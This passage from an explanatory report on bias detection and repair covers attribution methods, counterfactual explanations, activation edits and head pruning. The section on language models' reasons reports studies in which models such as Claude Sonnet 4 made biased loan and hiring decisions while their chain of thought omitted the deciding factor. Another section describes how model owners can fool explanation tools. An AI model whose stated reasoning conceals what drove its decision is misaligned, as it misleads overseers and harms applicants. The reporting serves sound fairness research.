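postcode = ½(0.40 − 0.55) + ½(0.40 − 0.55) = −0.15

group = ½(0.55 − 0.55) + ½(0.40 − 0.40) = 0

For conditional draws:

postcode = ½(0.40 − 0.55) + ½(0.40 − 0.46) = −0.105

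group = ½(0.46 − 0.55) + ½(0.40 − 0.40) = −0.045

Both calculations are correct, but they give different answers about whether the applicant's group mattered. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two definitions give the same result only if the inputs are independent of each other, and a proxy is by definition not independent of the trait it stands for.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that each definition suits a different purpose. They used a US health survey to train a model to predict death within five years, leaving out body mass index. With independent draws, body mass index received no credit. With conditional draws, it received some because it correlates with inputs the model did use, such as waist size. They suggest that conditional draws could expose a model that depends on a sensitive trait its builders excluded. They recommend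 independent draws for rejected borrowers who want to know what to change. In their test on data from a lending website, changing the inputs ranked highest with independent draws reduced the predicted risk of default much more than changing those ranked highest with conditional draws.

However, the −0.045 is less informative than it looks. It is half the difference between B's approval rate and the average, and anyone who can calculate it already has the approval rates by group. Every member of B gets the same figure, including northerners whom the model favours. Any other trait that is more common in the south, such as shopping at a particular supermarket, would also get a share.

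Attribution also depends on whom the applicant is compared with. Sarpong and Commey give an example of the same form as the model that rejected only people who both rented and had recently moved. If the applicant is compared with a homeowner who hasn't recently moved, renting and moving each get half the blame, but if the comparison is with a renter who hasn't recently moved, moving gets all of it. Attribution software often chooses the comparison by default. Courts face a similar problem when they choose a comparator in a discrimination case, but there the parties can argue about the choice.

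Attribution methods can differ even on which inputs matter most. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, which they want researchers to report along with the results.

### What would have changed the decision

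A counterfactual explanation tells people what would have needed to be different for them to get another result. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) give the example of a bank that refuses a loan to someone earning £30,000 but would have granted it if they earned £45,000. The applicant can understand this explanation without knowing the model's weights, and the bank can produce it without revealing them.

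To find such an explanation, a program searches for an altered file x′ that gets the desired result and is as close as possible to the real file x. Wachter and colleagues suggest measuring the distance as:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much input k typically varies between people. Dividing the change in each input by its MAD stops a £1,000 change in income from counting as a thousand times larger than one more year in a job.

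This kind of explanation can change a lot depending on how the distance between a person's real data and the altered data is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They then searched for the smallest changes to each student's data that would bring the prediction to the average. For one Black student, the search using raw units raised the earlier grade average from 3.3 to an unrealistic 5.3. When the researchers adjusted for how much each input varied, the search barely changed the grade average and raised the exam score from 28 to about 33. Both searches also changed the student's race to White, which was evidence that the model used race.

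Wachter and colleagues warn that race may have affected a decision even if a counterfactual explanation of it doesn't change the person's race, because the explanation describes only some of the facts the decision depended on. They expected large-scale statistics to work better than explanations of individual decisions for finding systematic bias.

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) imagine Kenji, a rejected job applicant who would have been hired with one more year of experience. The model would also have accepted him if he were White. If the employer reports only the smallest change that would have got him hired, he may hear only about the experience. That helps with his next application, but to contest this decision he needs to know about the role of his race. The two purposes tend to call for different explanations, since advice should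 concern things people can change, while discrimination law mostly protects traits they can't.

Testing each protected trait separately may not be enough. A model might reject a non-White woman, and still reject her if she were White or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a White man. Testing every combination of changes takes three counterfactuals for two binary traits and 1,023 for ten.

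Even the right counterfactual may prove only part of a discrimination claim. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder who failed to get jobs in the service industry after personality tests. Even if Behm would have got an interview with a better test result, proving discrimination would still require showing that his disorder caused the poor result and had little bearing on the job. Reports from Behm's earlier jobs could help show this, but another applicant with the same result might not have such reports.

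Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on a model. Kenji could then test the effect of race directly. This would help someone who suspects that a model uses a protected trait, but it would do little for the southern applicant in the postcode example, who could learn only that the postcode mattered.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness setting* (2023) describes a way to find such proxies. The method generates counterfactuals for a model that doesn't receive a sensitive trait, then uses a second model to guess that trait from each altered file. If the changes needed for approval make people look like members of the favoured group, the original model is probably using proxies. In the postcode example, 80% of southern applicants belong to B but only 20% of northern ones do, so an applicant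 who "moves" north changes from a likely member of B to a likely member of A. However, training the second model requires data on group membership, which a single applicant doesn't have.

### Explanations that hide a bias

Owners of a biased model may not want its explanations to be accurate. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that an owner could hide the bias even when two popular attribution tools are used to explain the model. SHAP estimates Shapley values, and LIME fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour around one case. Both test the model on artificial cases, which may not resemble any real person. Drawing age and work experience independently, for example, might produce a 20-year-old with 30 years of experience. The researchers built models that judged real cases purely by race or gender but behaved differently on the artificial ones, so the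 explanations looked harmless. They tested this on data about criminal defendants, American communities and German borrowers.

Such a model gave everyone of the same race the same answer, so a table of outcomes by race would have exposed it immediately. The bias was therefore detectable, but the result was a warning against relying on explanations to detect bias.

Researchers have since worked on defences against this kind of manipulation, including *SHLIME* (2025). But later work has found that a firm can mislead people without tampering with its model, by choosing which true explanation to give. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) reports that ten counterfactual algorithms gave widely varying explanations for the same credit refusal.

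*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an auditor could catch a firm giving only the explanations that suit it. In the paper's example, Bob's model rejects Alice for a loan. Bob tells her that she would have been approved if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. This is true, but she would also have been approved if she had been a man. Bob had said he preferred explanations with the fewest changes, so by his own rule he should have given her the one about gender.

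The researchers tested a similar case on a standard dataset, in which a provider secretly avoided explanations that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status. The provider claimed to choose the explanations with the fewest changes. An auditor who checked ten people found nothing wrong, but a check of 100 people found eight whose explanations broke the stated rule. Even this check required the provider's code and settings. Without the random seeds, which determine the program's random choices, an auditor could easily mistake deliberate selection for chance. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the runs that avoided sensitive traits changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted runs.

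Hinns and colleagues say it is impossible in general to eliminate fairwashing, the use of explanations to make a model look fairer than it is. They recommend reproducible and standardised procedures instead of trying to detect manipulation afterwards. A simpler option for an auditor with access to the model is to change the applicant's sex in every file and count how many decisions change. Selective explanations are a much bigger problem for someone like Alice, who receives a one-sentence explanation and can't run tests on the model.

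### The reasons a language model gives

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It can read like a loan officer's notes, and someone checking for bias might reasonably start there. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for factors that influenced models' decisions but were mostly missing from the chain of thought.

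Arcuschin and colleagues call a factor an unverbalized bias if it meets two conditions. Changing it must shift the model's yes-or-no decisions in one direction by a statistically significant amount, and the model must cite it as a justification in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flips. Dismissing the factor as irrelevant counts as citing it, but repeating a detail from the file doesn't. They use "bias" for any systematic effect, fair or unfair, so a preference for applicants who write formally would qualify.

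For each task, a language model read 30 sample applications and suggested factors that might affect the decisions, which it had not seen. Other models then wrote two versions of each application, meant to differ in only one factor, and discarded factors for which the versions also differed in other ways. The researchers gave both versions to the model under test and compared its decisions.

They used McNemar's test, which considers only the pairs in which the decision flipped. Suppose a model sees 1,000 pairs of loan applications that differ only in the applicant's religion. In 70 pairs it approves only the member of a minority religion, and in 30 it approves only the member of the majority religion. The approval rates then differ by (70 − 30)/1,000, or 4 percentage points, and the test statistic is:

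(70 − 30)² / (70 + 30) = 16

If religion made no difference, a result this extreme would occur by chance about once in 16,000 tests. The researchers needed strong evidence because they tested dozens of factors on each model, and a few would have passed a weaker standard by luck.

The study tested seven models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3. The models decided whether to interview job applicants, approve loans and admit students to university. The hiring task used 1,336 pairings of a résumé with a job description, while the 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 student applications were synthetic.

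In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applicants from the majority religion. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision differed between the two versions of an application. In one pair, the model described the same debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable in one version and as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other.

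Another pair concerned a janitor who reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude called the income "exceptionally high for a janitor", raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, Claude called the same figure "a strong income level" and approved the loan. Across all pairs for this factor, minority applicants had an advantage of 6 points, and Claude cited ethnicity in 1.7% of the flipped decisions.

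Either explanation would look reasonable to someone who saw only one version. But even the pair doesn't prove that ethnicity decided the janitor's case. The models chose their words partly at random, so the decision might have flipped if Claude had read the same application twice. This bias, too, is visible only across many pairs, where flips favoured one group more often than the other.

The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6 points. In six of the models, all 22 results on gender favoured women, and all 21 on race or ethnicity favoured minorities. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training may have overcorrected for earlier biases, but they didn't test this. They also warn that the altered applications may have differed in unintended ways. The effects in hiring were smaller than those Karvonen and Marks had found earlier with the same résumés.

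These results don't mean that stated reasoning usually leaves out what matters. In the loan task, the researchers had 152 factors to test on Claude. They dropped 127 because the model cited them too often to count as hidden, found no significant effect for 22, and reported three as unverbalized biases. Models also sometimes cited a factor that had a large effect. In a follow-up hiring test, good English raised the chance of an interview by 21.5 percentage points, and the model cited it in 79% of the responses the researchers checked.

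The 127 dropped factors don't show that the reasoning was accurate either. The researchers removed 68 of them before testing whether they had any effect, because Claude often cited them in its ordinary responses. Under the 30% threshold, a factor could also go unmentioned in most flipped decisions and still be dropped. Grok mentioned applicants' backgrounds much more often than the other models did, but in loan decisions it called them irrelevant. Under the researchers' definition, this counts as citing them, even if the background affected the decision.

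Reasoning can also be logically coherent and still end in a biased answer. In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) asked five language models questions about men and women that could not be answered from the information given, so the correct response was always to say so. Asking the models to think step by step raised the share of correct responses from 43% to 76% for one model on one set of questions, but lowered it from 82% to 75% for another model on a different set. Pearman and colleagues classified more than 27,000 pieces of reasoning and found logically coherent reasoning about as often before biased answers as before correct ones. A reviewer who checks only whether the reasoning makes sense could therefore miss the bias.

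### How well people report their own reasons

People also give plausible reasons that leave out what influenced them. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes a study that asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that it had affected them when asked. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with general ideas about what would plausibly cause it, because they can't observe the actual cause.

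The shoppers resemble the bystanders in Latané and Darley's experiments, who denied that the presence of others had affected them. They also resemble Claude in the janitor's case, except that the shoppers explained a choice they had already made, while a language model's reasoning comes before its answer and can influence it. None of these studies gave people and models the same files and compared how often each left out a real influence, so they don't show whether people's or models' explanations are less reliable.

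A model's account is easier to check than a person's. Nisbett and Wilson could show that the position of the stockings affected shoppers in general, but not what a particular shopper would have chosen if the order had been different. A researcher can give a model each version of the janitor's loan application a thousand times and measure how much ethnicity changes this applicant's chance of approval. Arcuschin and colleagues ran each version only once because they were looking for patterns across applicants, but an auditor investigating one complaint could run each many times.

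### Which methods detect bias and which explain it

Paired tests are the best of these methods for finding out whether a trait in the file affects decisions. If the two versions differ only in that trait, the test also shows that the trait caused any difference in the decisions. A model's stated reasoning can help if it cites race or sex, but reasoning that mentions neither is little evidence that they had no effect. Neither method is enough for the postcode model, which doesn't receive the trait in question.

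| Method applied to the postcode model | Does it detect B's disadvantage? | What does it identify as a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing approval rates by group | Yes | Nothing |
| Changing only the applicant's group | No | Nothing, but it rules out direct use of group |
| Attribution with independent draws | No | Postcode |
| Attribution with conditional draws | Yes | Postcode and group, though the model never uses group |
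| A counterfactual explanation | No | Postcode, if the lender mentions it |

An investigator who knows each applicant's group can combine the first and third methods. With independent draws, postcode gets +0.15 for a northerner and −0.15 for a southerner. Its average share is 0.8 × 0.15 − 0.2 × 0.15 = +0.09 in group A and −0.09 in group B. The difference, 0.18, equals the entire gap in approval rates. With more inputs, the same calculation would divide the gap among them, because each applicant's shares always add up to the difference between the model's output for that applicant and its average output. Attribution is therefore much more useful for explaining a gap between groups than for determining whether one rejected applicant suffered discrimination.

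The explanation still shows only how the finished model produces the gap. Every method in the table would give the same result whether the postcode got its weight from past prejudice, too little data or a real difference in default rates. To tell these apart, an investigator would need the training data and the lender's reasons for choosing the outcome the model was trained to predict.

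## Whether bias can be traced to parts of a model and removed there

Attribution, counterfactual explanations and paired tests all examine a model from the outside. Someone who has a language model's files can also read and change the numbers it computes while producing an answer. If a bias were located in one part of the model, they might be able to remove that part and leave the rest unchanged.

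Where bias is located in a model could also affect who should deal with it. *Breaking Down Bias* (Ma, Salinas and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a few neurons produced racial bias in every use of a model, its developer could remove them once for everybody. If the bias took a different form in each use, the companies using the model would be better placed to fix it.

### Activations, heads and directions

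A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. A series of layers then updates these numbers, which are called the model's activations. Activations depend on the text, unlike the model's weights, which stay the same after training.

Part of each layer consists of attention heads, which move information between tokens. For each token, a head decides how much weight to give to the tokens up to that point, and passes on a blend of their information in those proportions. In a sentence about Tamika that later says "she", for example, a head might carry information from the name to the pronoun. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model from Meta, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads in all. A neuron is a smaller unit, a single number inside a layer. Researchers can remove a head or a neuron by setting its output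 to zero. (Companies also prune models to save money, but then they look for the parts that matter least, not for the parts that cause bias.)

Information about race or gender can be spread across many heads and neurons. A language model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, which marks a position much as two numbers mark a position on a map. If tokens in texts about men tend to lie in one region and tokens in texts about women in another, the line between the centres of the two regions is a direction. A token's position along that line indicates how strongly the model associates it with men or women. The direction may combine tiny contributions from thousands of numbers, none of which means much alone.

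### An edit that removed a hiring bias

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used directions to reduce bias in models that screen job applicants. They first tested whether written instructions against discrimination would be enough. They gave each model 111 real IT résumés with the names and pronouns changed, included one of four such instructions in every prompt, and asked whether to interview the candidate. In this simple setting, the interview rates of Black and White candidates differed by less than 2 percentage points in all four open models they tested.

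The gaps came back when the researchers added details that a real employer might include. Adding the job's location and a description of company culture from Meta's careers page raised the gap in Mistral Small 24B from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking the commercial models to reason briefly before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the researchers also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The largest gap in any test was 12 points. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes instructions failing in a similar way in Japanese hiring.

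Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's careers page caused this, but deleting it made little difference. The direction of the bias may depend on the generation of the model. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found that an OpenAI model from 2023 favoured White candidates by 2.1 points, one from 2024 favoured Black candidates by 0.6 points, and one from 2026 showed no gap.

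The models' stated reasoning didn't reveal the bias. The researchers examined Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning on 63 résumés for which its decision changed with the candidate's name and pronouns, and found no mention of race or gender as a factor. One résumé described a long military career in IT. Claude called the candidate's skills transferable and recommended an interview when the name was Tamika Williams, but when the name was Todd Baker, it counted the lack of experience at a modern technology company against him and rejected him.

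Karvonen and Marks then edited the activations of the open models. They first ran each model on made-up scenarios by Tamkin and colleagues about matters such as hiring and credit, in versions that differed in the person's race. At each layer, they averaged the activations separately for the White and Black versions, which gave two lists of numbers, r₊ and r₋.

The next step was to find the direction between the means. They subtracted one mean from the other and divided each number by its standard deviation σ, so that numbers that vary a lot anyway would not dominate. They then rescaled the result to a length of 1:

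u = (r₊ − r₋) / σ, rescaled to length 1

To find the position of any list v along this direction, one multiplies v and u number by number and adds up the results, which mathematicians write as v · u. The midpoint b lies halfway between the positions of the two group means:

b = ½ (r₊ · u + r₋ · u)

Finally, as the model reads a résumé, the edit shifts the activations v of every token to the midpoint:

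v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

The researchers did the same for gender, and applied both shifts in every layer.

Suppose a model used only two numbers per token, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the means were (5, 0) for White people and (2, 4) for Black people. The difference is (3, −4), which has length 5, so u is (0.6, −0.8). Along this direction, the White mean is at 3 and the Black mean is at −2, so the midpoint is 0.5. A token with activations (6, 2) is at 3.6 − 1.6 = 2, which is 1.5 above the midpoint. Subtracting 1.5 times u moves the token to (5.1, 3.2), which is at 0.5 along u.

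All the other tokens also end up at 0.5 along u, so this direction no longer separates the groups. The edit doesn't change the components at right angles to u. A later layer could reconstruct a candidate's race from other clues, so it makes sense to repeat the edit in each layer. Setting every position to zero would have been simpler than using the midpoint, but in early trials this left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

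The edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points in every test and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the researchers replaced the names with membership of a college's alumni network. The models had favoured candidates from the historically Black institutions Howard and Morehouse over candidates from Georgetown and Emory. An edit built from other clues to race shrank this gap too, which suggests that the models had been using the colleges as a proxy for race and not just as a sign of prestige.

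The side effects varied between models. The table shows their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the share of candidates they recommended for interview in the realistic setting.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Interview rate before | Interview rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | 39.7% | 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | 79.6% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | 83.1% | 86.7% |
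| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | 53.5% | 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to correcting the bias. That can't fully explain the increase for Gemma-3 12B. If two groups of equal size are 12 points apart, raising the lower one to the level of the higher one adds only 6 points to the average. Also closing a gender gap of the same size would add 6 more, but the rate rose by 13.5 points. The edit therefore seems to have made this model more lenient towards everyone, which an employer who measured only the gap would not notice.

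The tests covered one field of work and compared only Black with White candidates and women with men. The prompts also lacked the detailed job descriptions that real screening would use.

### How far a repair carries

Karvonen and Marks took their directions from made-up scenarios and tested them on real résumés because an earlier repair, in Nguyen and Tan's *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025), had transferred poorly. Nguyen and Tan had looked for the part of a model's activations that represents race. They gave two small models invented university applicants with different grades, activities and names, then searched for a set of directions along which copying one applicant's activations to another would have the same effect on the decision as changing the name. The best sets did this in 74% to 85% of cases.

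Averaging the part of the activations that represents race across applicants of different races reduced the bias of Google's Gemma 2B by 37% to 57%. Averaging along the directions found for admissions also reduced the model's bias in hiring. But changing the prompt format or stating an applicant's race outright could make the method fail, and the results for Llama 3.2 3B were weaker. Even when the method worked, it was not very localised, since it involved 500 of a possible 2,048 directions.

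The edit by Karvonen and Marks may have transferred better because their models were larger, they edited every layer, or they found directions with a different method. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell why.

A repair can also work on a simple task and fail on a realistic one. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to study two Gemma 2 models. This tool represents a model's activations as thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. When the models read hospital notes, the feature that best predicted that a patient was Black responded to the words "African American", but also to cocaine use and incarceration.

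When this feature was strengthened, the share of patients rated at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. None of the models' reasoning mentioned race. Strengthening the corresponding feature for White patients changed little.

Ahsan and Wallace then tried switching the feature off. When they asked the smaller model to invent patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of the patients were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced this to 64%, and switching off the feature reduced it to 46%. On more realistic tasks, such as judging a patient's risk from clinical notes, switching it off did not reliably reduce bias, even though the feature can cause biased answers.

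Ma and colleagues measured transfer in more detail. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct what opening offer to make for something a named person was selling, such as a car or a piano. They used 64 names, each typical of either Black or White Americans, and ran each prompt 100 times. The model suggested lower offers to sellers with Black names. For the ten products with the largest gaps, chosen from a list of 30, these offers averaged 0.59 standard deviations lower. If offers for a car had a standard deviation of $1,000, for example, a gap of that size would be $590.

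They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the model's calculations in prompts with a Black name and in prompts with a White name, then removed the neurons that ranked in the top 40% for Black names but not in the top 35% for White names. They also tried removing attention heads, which they ranked by how strongly any later token attended to the name. The table shows the average gap on the ten purchase prompts.

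| Prompts used to choose what to remove | Gap after removing neurons | Gap after removing heads |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| The same purchase prompt | +0.07 | −0.17 |
| The nine other purchase prompts | −0.20 | −0.31 |
| Nine prompts on other subjects | −0.37 | −0.57 |

Removing neurons almost eliminated the bias when Ma and colleagues tested the model on the same prompt they had used to choose the neurons. Removing neurons chosen with prompts on other subjects reduced it by only 37%. The researchers round this to about 40% and describe it as the result of applying a fix for financial decisions to commercial ones, but only three of the nine prompts concerned finance. The others asked about services, such as tax preparation, and activities, such as skiing.

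The change of subject may not fully explain the decline. For the broader repairs, the researchers removed only neurons they had identified with all nine prompts. The repair that transferred worst therefore also made the fewest changes to the model, and might have worked better if it had been larger. Removing an equal number of neurons each time would help separate the two explanations.

At least 98% of the answers stayed within the original model's range of prices, so the edited models could still do this task. Ma and colleagues did not report how well the edited models did on other tasks.

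### The deployer's liability

Ma and colleagues conclude that racial bias is partly a general concept in the model and partly specific to each context. They therefore argue that the law should place some responsibility on deployers, the companies that use a model for a particular purpose. A developer can't anticipate every use of a general-purpose model and may lack the private data needed for testing, whereas a deployer knows what it is using the model for.

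Ma and colleagues see support for this in the EU's AI Act, which gives deployers of high-risk systems duties of their own. They also discuss Mobley v. Workday, and think that if a vendor like Workday built its software on someone else's general-purpose model, the model's developer would be a less effective target for liability unless the developer could get data on how the software was used.

The inference about testing is stronger than the one about repair. A deployer is well placed to discover that a model makes lower offers to Black sellers, but if it rents the model over the internet, it usually can't edit the model's neurons. It could choose another model or press the developer for a fix. Karvonen and Marks also built their edit from generic scenarios before applying it to hiring, and a developer could do the same without seeing any employer's data. Results from one pruning method on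 one small model are a weak basis for dividing legal responsibility.

### Whether particular heads produce bias

Some researchers claim more specifically that certain attention heads generate bias. In *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. They asked for either a direct answer or step-by-step reasoning, and had another language model judge whether each answer was fair. The judge's instructions mostly defined a fair answer as one that refused to choose. By this measure, 58% of Llama-3.1-8B's direct answers were unfair, compared with 22% when it reasoned first.

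Han and colleagues scored each head by how closely its output matched the beginning of the model's answer, and looked for heads that scored highly on unfair answers but not on fair ones. When they removed these heads, unfair direct answers fell from 58% to 28% for Llama and from 32% to 11% for Qwen2.5-7B. Llama's accuracy on a knowledge test also fell, from 58.8% to 52.1%. This was a larger loss than in any model Karvonen and Marks edited, though the tests were different.

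Removing two attention heads together can have a different effect from removing each alone, so Dasu, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Pruning*, searched for good combinations to remove. They reported up to 40% less gender bias, measured by differences in how toxic a model's text about different groups was. Jahan (2026), in *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads*, kept the heads and removed only the part of their output that changed most when "he" and "she" were swapped. In BERT, an older and much smaller model, this reduced the average difference in confidence between the two pronouns from 46 points to 19 without making the model worse at predicting text. Jahan says the method offers candidate locations for the bias, "not a causal explanation".

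Alam (2026) audited this family of methods in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, concentrating on the one by Han and colleagues. Alam found the same large difference between direct and reasoned answers in Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The open question was whether the heads that Han and colleagues' method selects are related to that difference.

Alam first suspected that the method was really picking out heads that respond to answer length. A model can choose a group in a few words, but it usually explains a refusal. Alam therefore scored all the heads again by comparing long answers with short ones, ignoring fairness. The two sets of scores had a correlation of −0.950 in Qwen and −0.768 in Llama, so the heads that scored highest for unfairness were mostly those least active in long answers. Four further checks also suggested that the method was detecting length.

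An experiment then showed this explanation was wrong. Alam gave Qwen the same 60 questions with four kinds of instruction: answer directly, reason step by step, choose and explain in detail, or answer in one short sentence. This produced long unfair answers and short fair ones, which had been scarce before. Length explained only 1% of the variation in the selected heads' scores among the one-sentence answers, and its correlation with the scores was slightly positive among the step-by-step answers.

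The strong overall correlation came from mixing answers to different instructions, much as Berkeley's overall admission figures mixed departments with different acceptance rates. The instruction alone explained 64% of the variation in the scores. Alam had predicted that the heads would track length, but reports that the prediction failed.

Even with length ruled out, the heads may track whether an answer names a social group rather than whether it is biased. Alam's rules could label an answer unfair only if it named a group, and nearly all the one-sentence answers they labelled fair avoided naming one, for instance by saying that gender does not determine a trait.

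| | Names a group | Names no group |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled unfair | 47 | 0 |
| Labelled fair | 1 | 12 |

The usual measure of association for such a table is φ, which is 1 when two labels always coincide:

φ = (47 × 12 − 0 × 1) / √(47 × 13 × 48 × 12) = 0.95

A head that only responded to words such as "men" would therefore get almost the same score as a head that made the model prefer men. More answers of the same kind would not help, because the two labels would still coincide. Alam suggests changing the test, for example by measuring the probability the model gives to each of a fixed set of answers. Methods that compare sentences differing in one word, like Jahan's, avoid the problem of length but may have a similar problem, since the difference they measure coincides with the presence of that word.

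Alam then removed the selected heads and asked 80 new questions. Part of Han and colleagues' formula was ambiguous, so Alam tried two interpretations of it on each model.

| Model and reading | Unfair answers before | Unfair answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, final layer | 76% | 78% |
| Qwen, matching layer | 76% | 87% |
| Llama, matching layer | 71% | 80% |
| Llama, final layer | 71% | 58% (excluded) |

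The only apparent improvement came from a damaged model, and Alam excluded that result because Alam's rules could not classify 31% of the model's answers as fair or unfair. Counting such answers as "not unfair" would make the change to the model look even more effective, although the model had only become less able to answer.

The experiment might have been too small to detect an improvement, so Alam also removed heads that scored highly on fair answers but not on unfair ones. Across the two models, 21 answers changed from fair to unfair and none changed the other way. The experiment could therefore detect an effect on refusals, but removing the sets of heads Alam selected as biased never reduced unfairness.

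When different sets of randomly chosen heads were removed from the same layers, the share of Qwen's answers that were unfair ranged from 64% to 100%. Research in this area often compares a method with just one random set, which could make almost any method look good or bad. Alam also found that the wording of the prompt affected the answers much more than the selected heads did. Qwen gave unfair answers to 97% of one set of questions when it was told to play a character, and to 18% when it wasn't.

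This single-author audit covers only two models, each with 7 to 8 billion parameters and stored in 4 bits. Alam used 60 questions to select heads, compared with Han and colleagues' 2,516, and was the only person who checked the automatic labels by hand. Another reading of the formula might still select heads that work. Han and colleagues' edited Llama also solved 82% of a set of maths problems, so it can't have been broken in general, though this doesn't show how well it answered the questions about social groups. Alam claims only that this procedure fails to show bias in attention heads, not that there is none.

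### What a successful edit proves

Even if removing a head had reduced unfairness, it would not have shown that the bias came from that head. In the postcode example, a lender could close the gap by adding points to every southern application just before the final decision. This would work whatever had caused the low scores.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows that a successful edit may not reveal where a model stores a behavior, though it tested truthfulness rather than bias. Earlier researchers had identified 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B that seemed to encode whether an answer was true. Adjusting these heads made the model more truthful, while adjusting random heads in the same way had much less effect. Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible adjustment for each set. Adjusting the 16 identified heads now worked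 about as well as retraining the whole model, but adjusting 16 random heads often did too. When they adjusted 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, five of the adjustments worked as well as full retraining.

If editing any of several parts of a model changes a behaviour equally well, a successful edit to one part is little evidence that the behaviour is located there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) makes a similar point: such experiments don't show whether editing a particular component is necessary or the best option.

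Alam's findings are therefore compatible with those of Karvonen and Marks, who edited every layer and so did not need to identify which one produced the bias. Their edit made it harder for the models to distinguish candidates by race or gender at whichever layer that distinction would have affected the decision.

This may also help explain why their repair carried over better than the one by Ma and colleagues. A model might represent a person's race similarly in many situations but use it differently when setting a price than when screening a résumé. Removing the information about race could then work in both cases, while removing neurons involved in only one use would not. Nguyen and Tan's results count against a simple version of this idea, because changing the prompt alone could alter how their models represented race. Anyone relying on such an edit would still have to test it with their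 own prompts and retest it after changing them.

The edit also does not show why the models came to favour Black and female candidates. It could have worked equally well whether they learned the preference from their original training text or from later training meant to make them fair.

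## Whether repairs work better on models than on people

Karvonen and Marks reduced a bias without finding out where it came from, so it's possible to repair a bias without first explaining it. Mullainathan's claim that biased algorithms are easier to fix than biased people is about repairs of this kind. In a column reprinted by the Deccan Herald, he compares a biased algorithm to a camera that doesn't register dark skin, and a biased person to a photographer who fails to see dark-skinned people. The camera is easier to fix, but the comparison fits some models much less well than others, and people disagree about what counts as fixing a model.

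### Data, objective and threshold

The builders of a scoring model can change the data it learns from, the objective it is trained to optimize, or the threshold that turns its scores into decisions. The repair of the health-risk program changed the data by giving the model a different outcome to predict.

If the recorded outcomes reflect prejudice and no better ones exist, a builder can make some records count for more than others. A standard method called reweighing gives each record with group g and outcome y the weight:

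w(g, y) = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y)

P(g) is the share of all records that come from the group, P(y) is the share that have the outcome, and P(g, y) is the share with both. Suppose a lender's staff approved 64% of group A and 46% of group B, as in the postcode example. Approved members of B make up 23% of the records. They would make up 27.5% if approval didn't depend on group, so each of them counts as 27.5/23, or about 1.2 records. Each approved member of A counts as about 0.86. In the weighted records, both groups have an approval rate of 55%.

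If the finished model is given only an applicant's area and learns the weighted approval rate there, it will approve 65% of northerners and 45% of southerners, so the gap between A and B will only fall from 18 percentage points to 12. Reweighing removes the link between group and approval, but the staff also favoured northerners within each group, and the model can still learn that preference.

Changing the objective allows a builder to act on the gap directly, by adding a penalty for it:

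loss = prediction error + λ × (gap between groups)²

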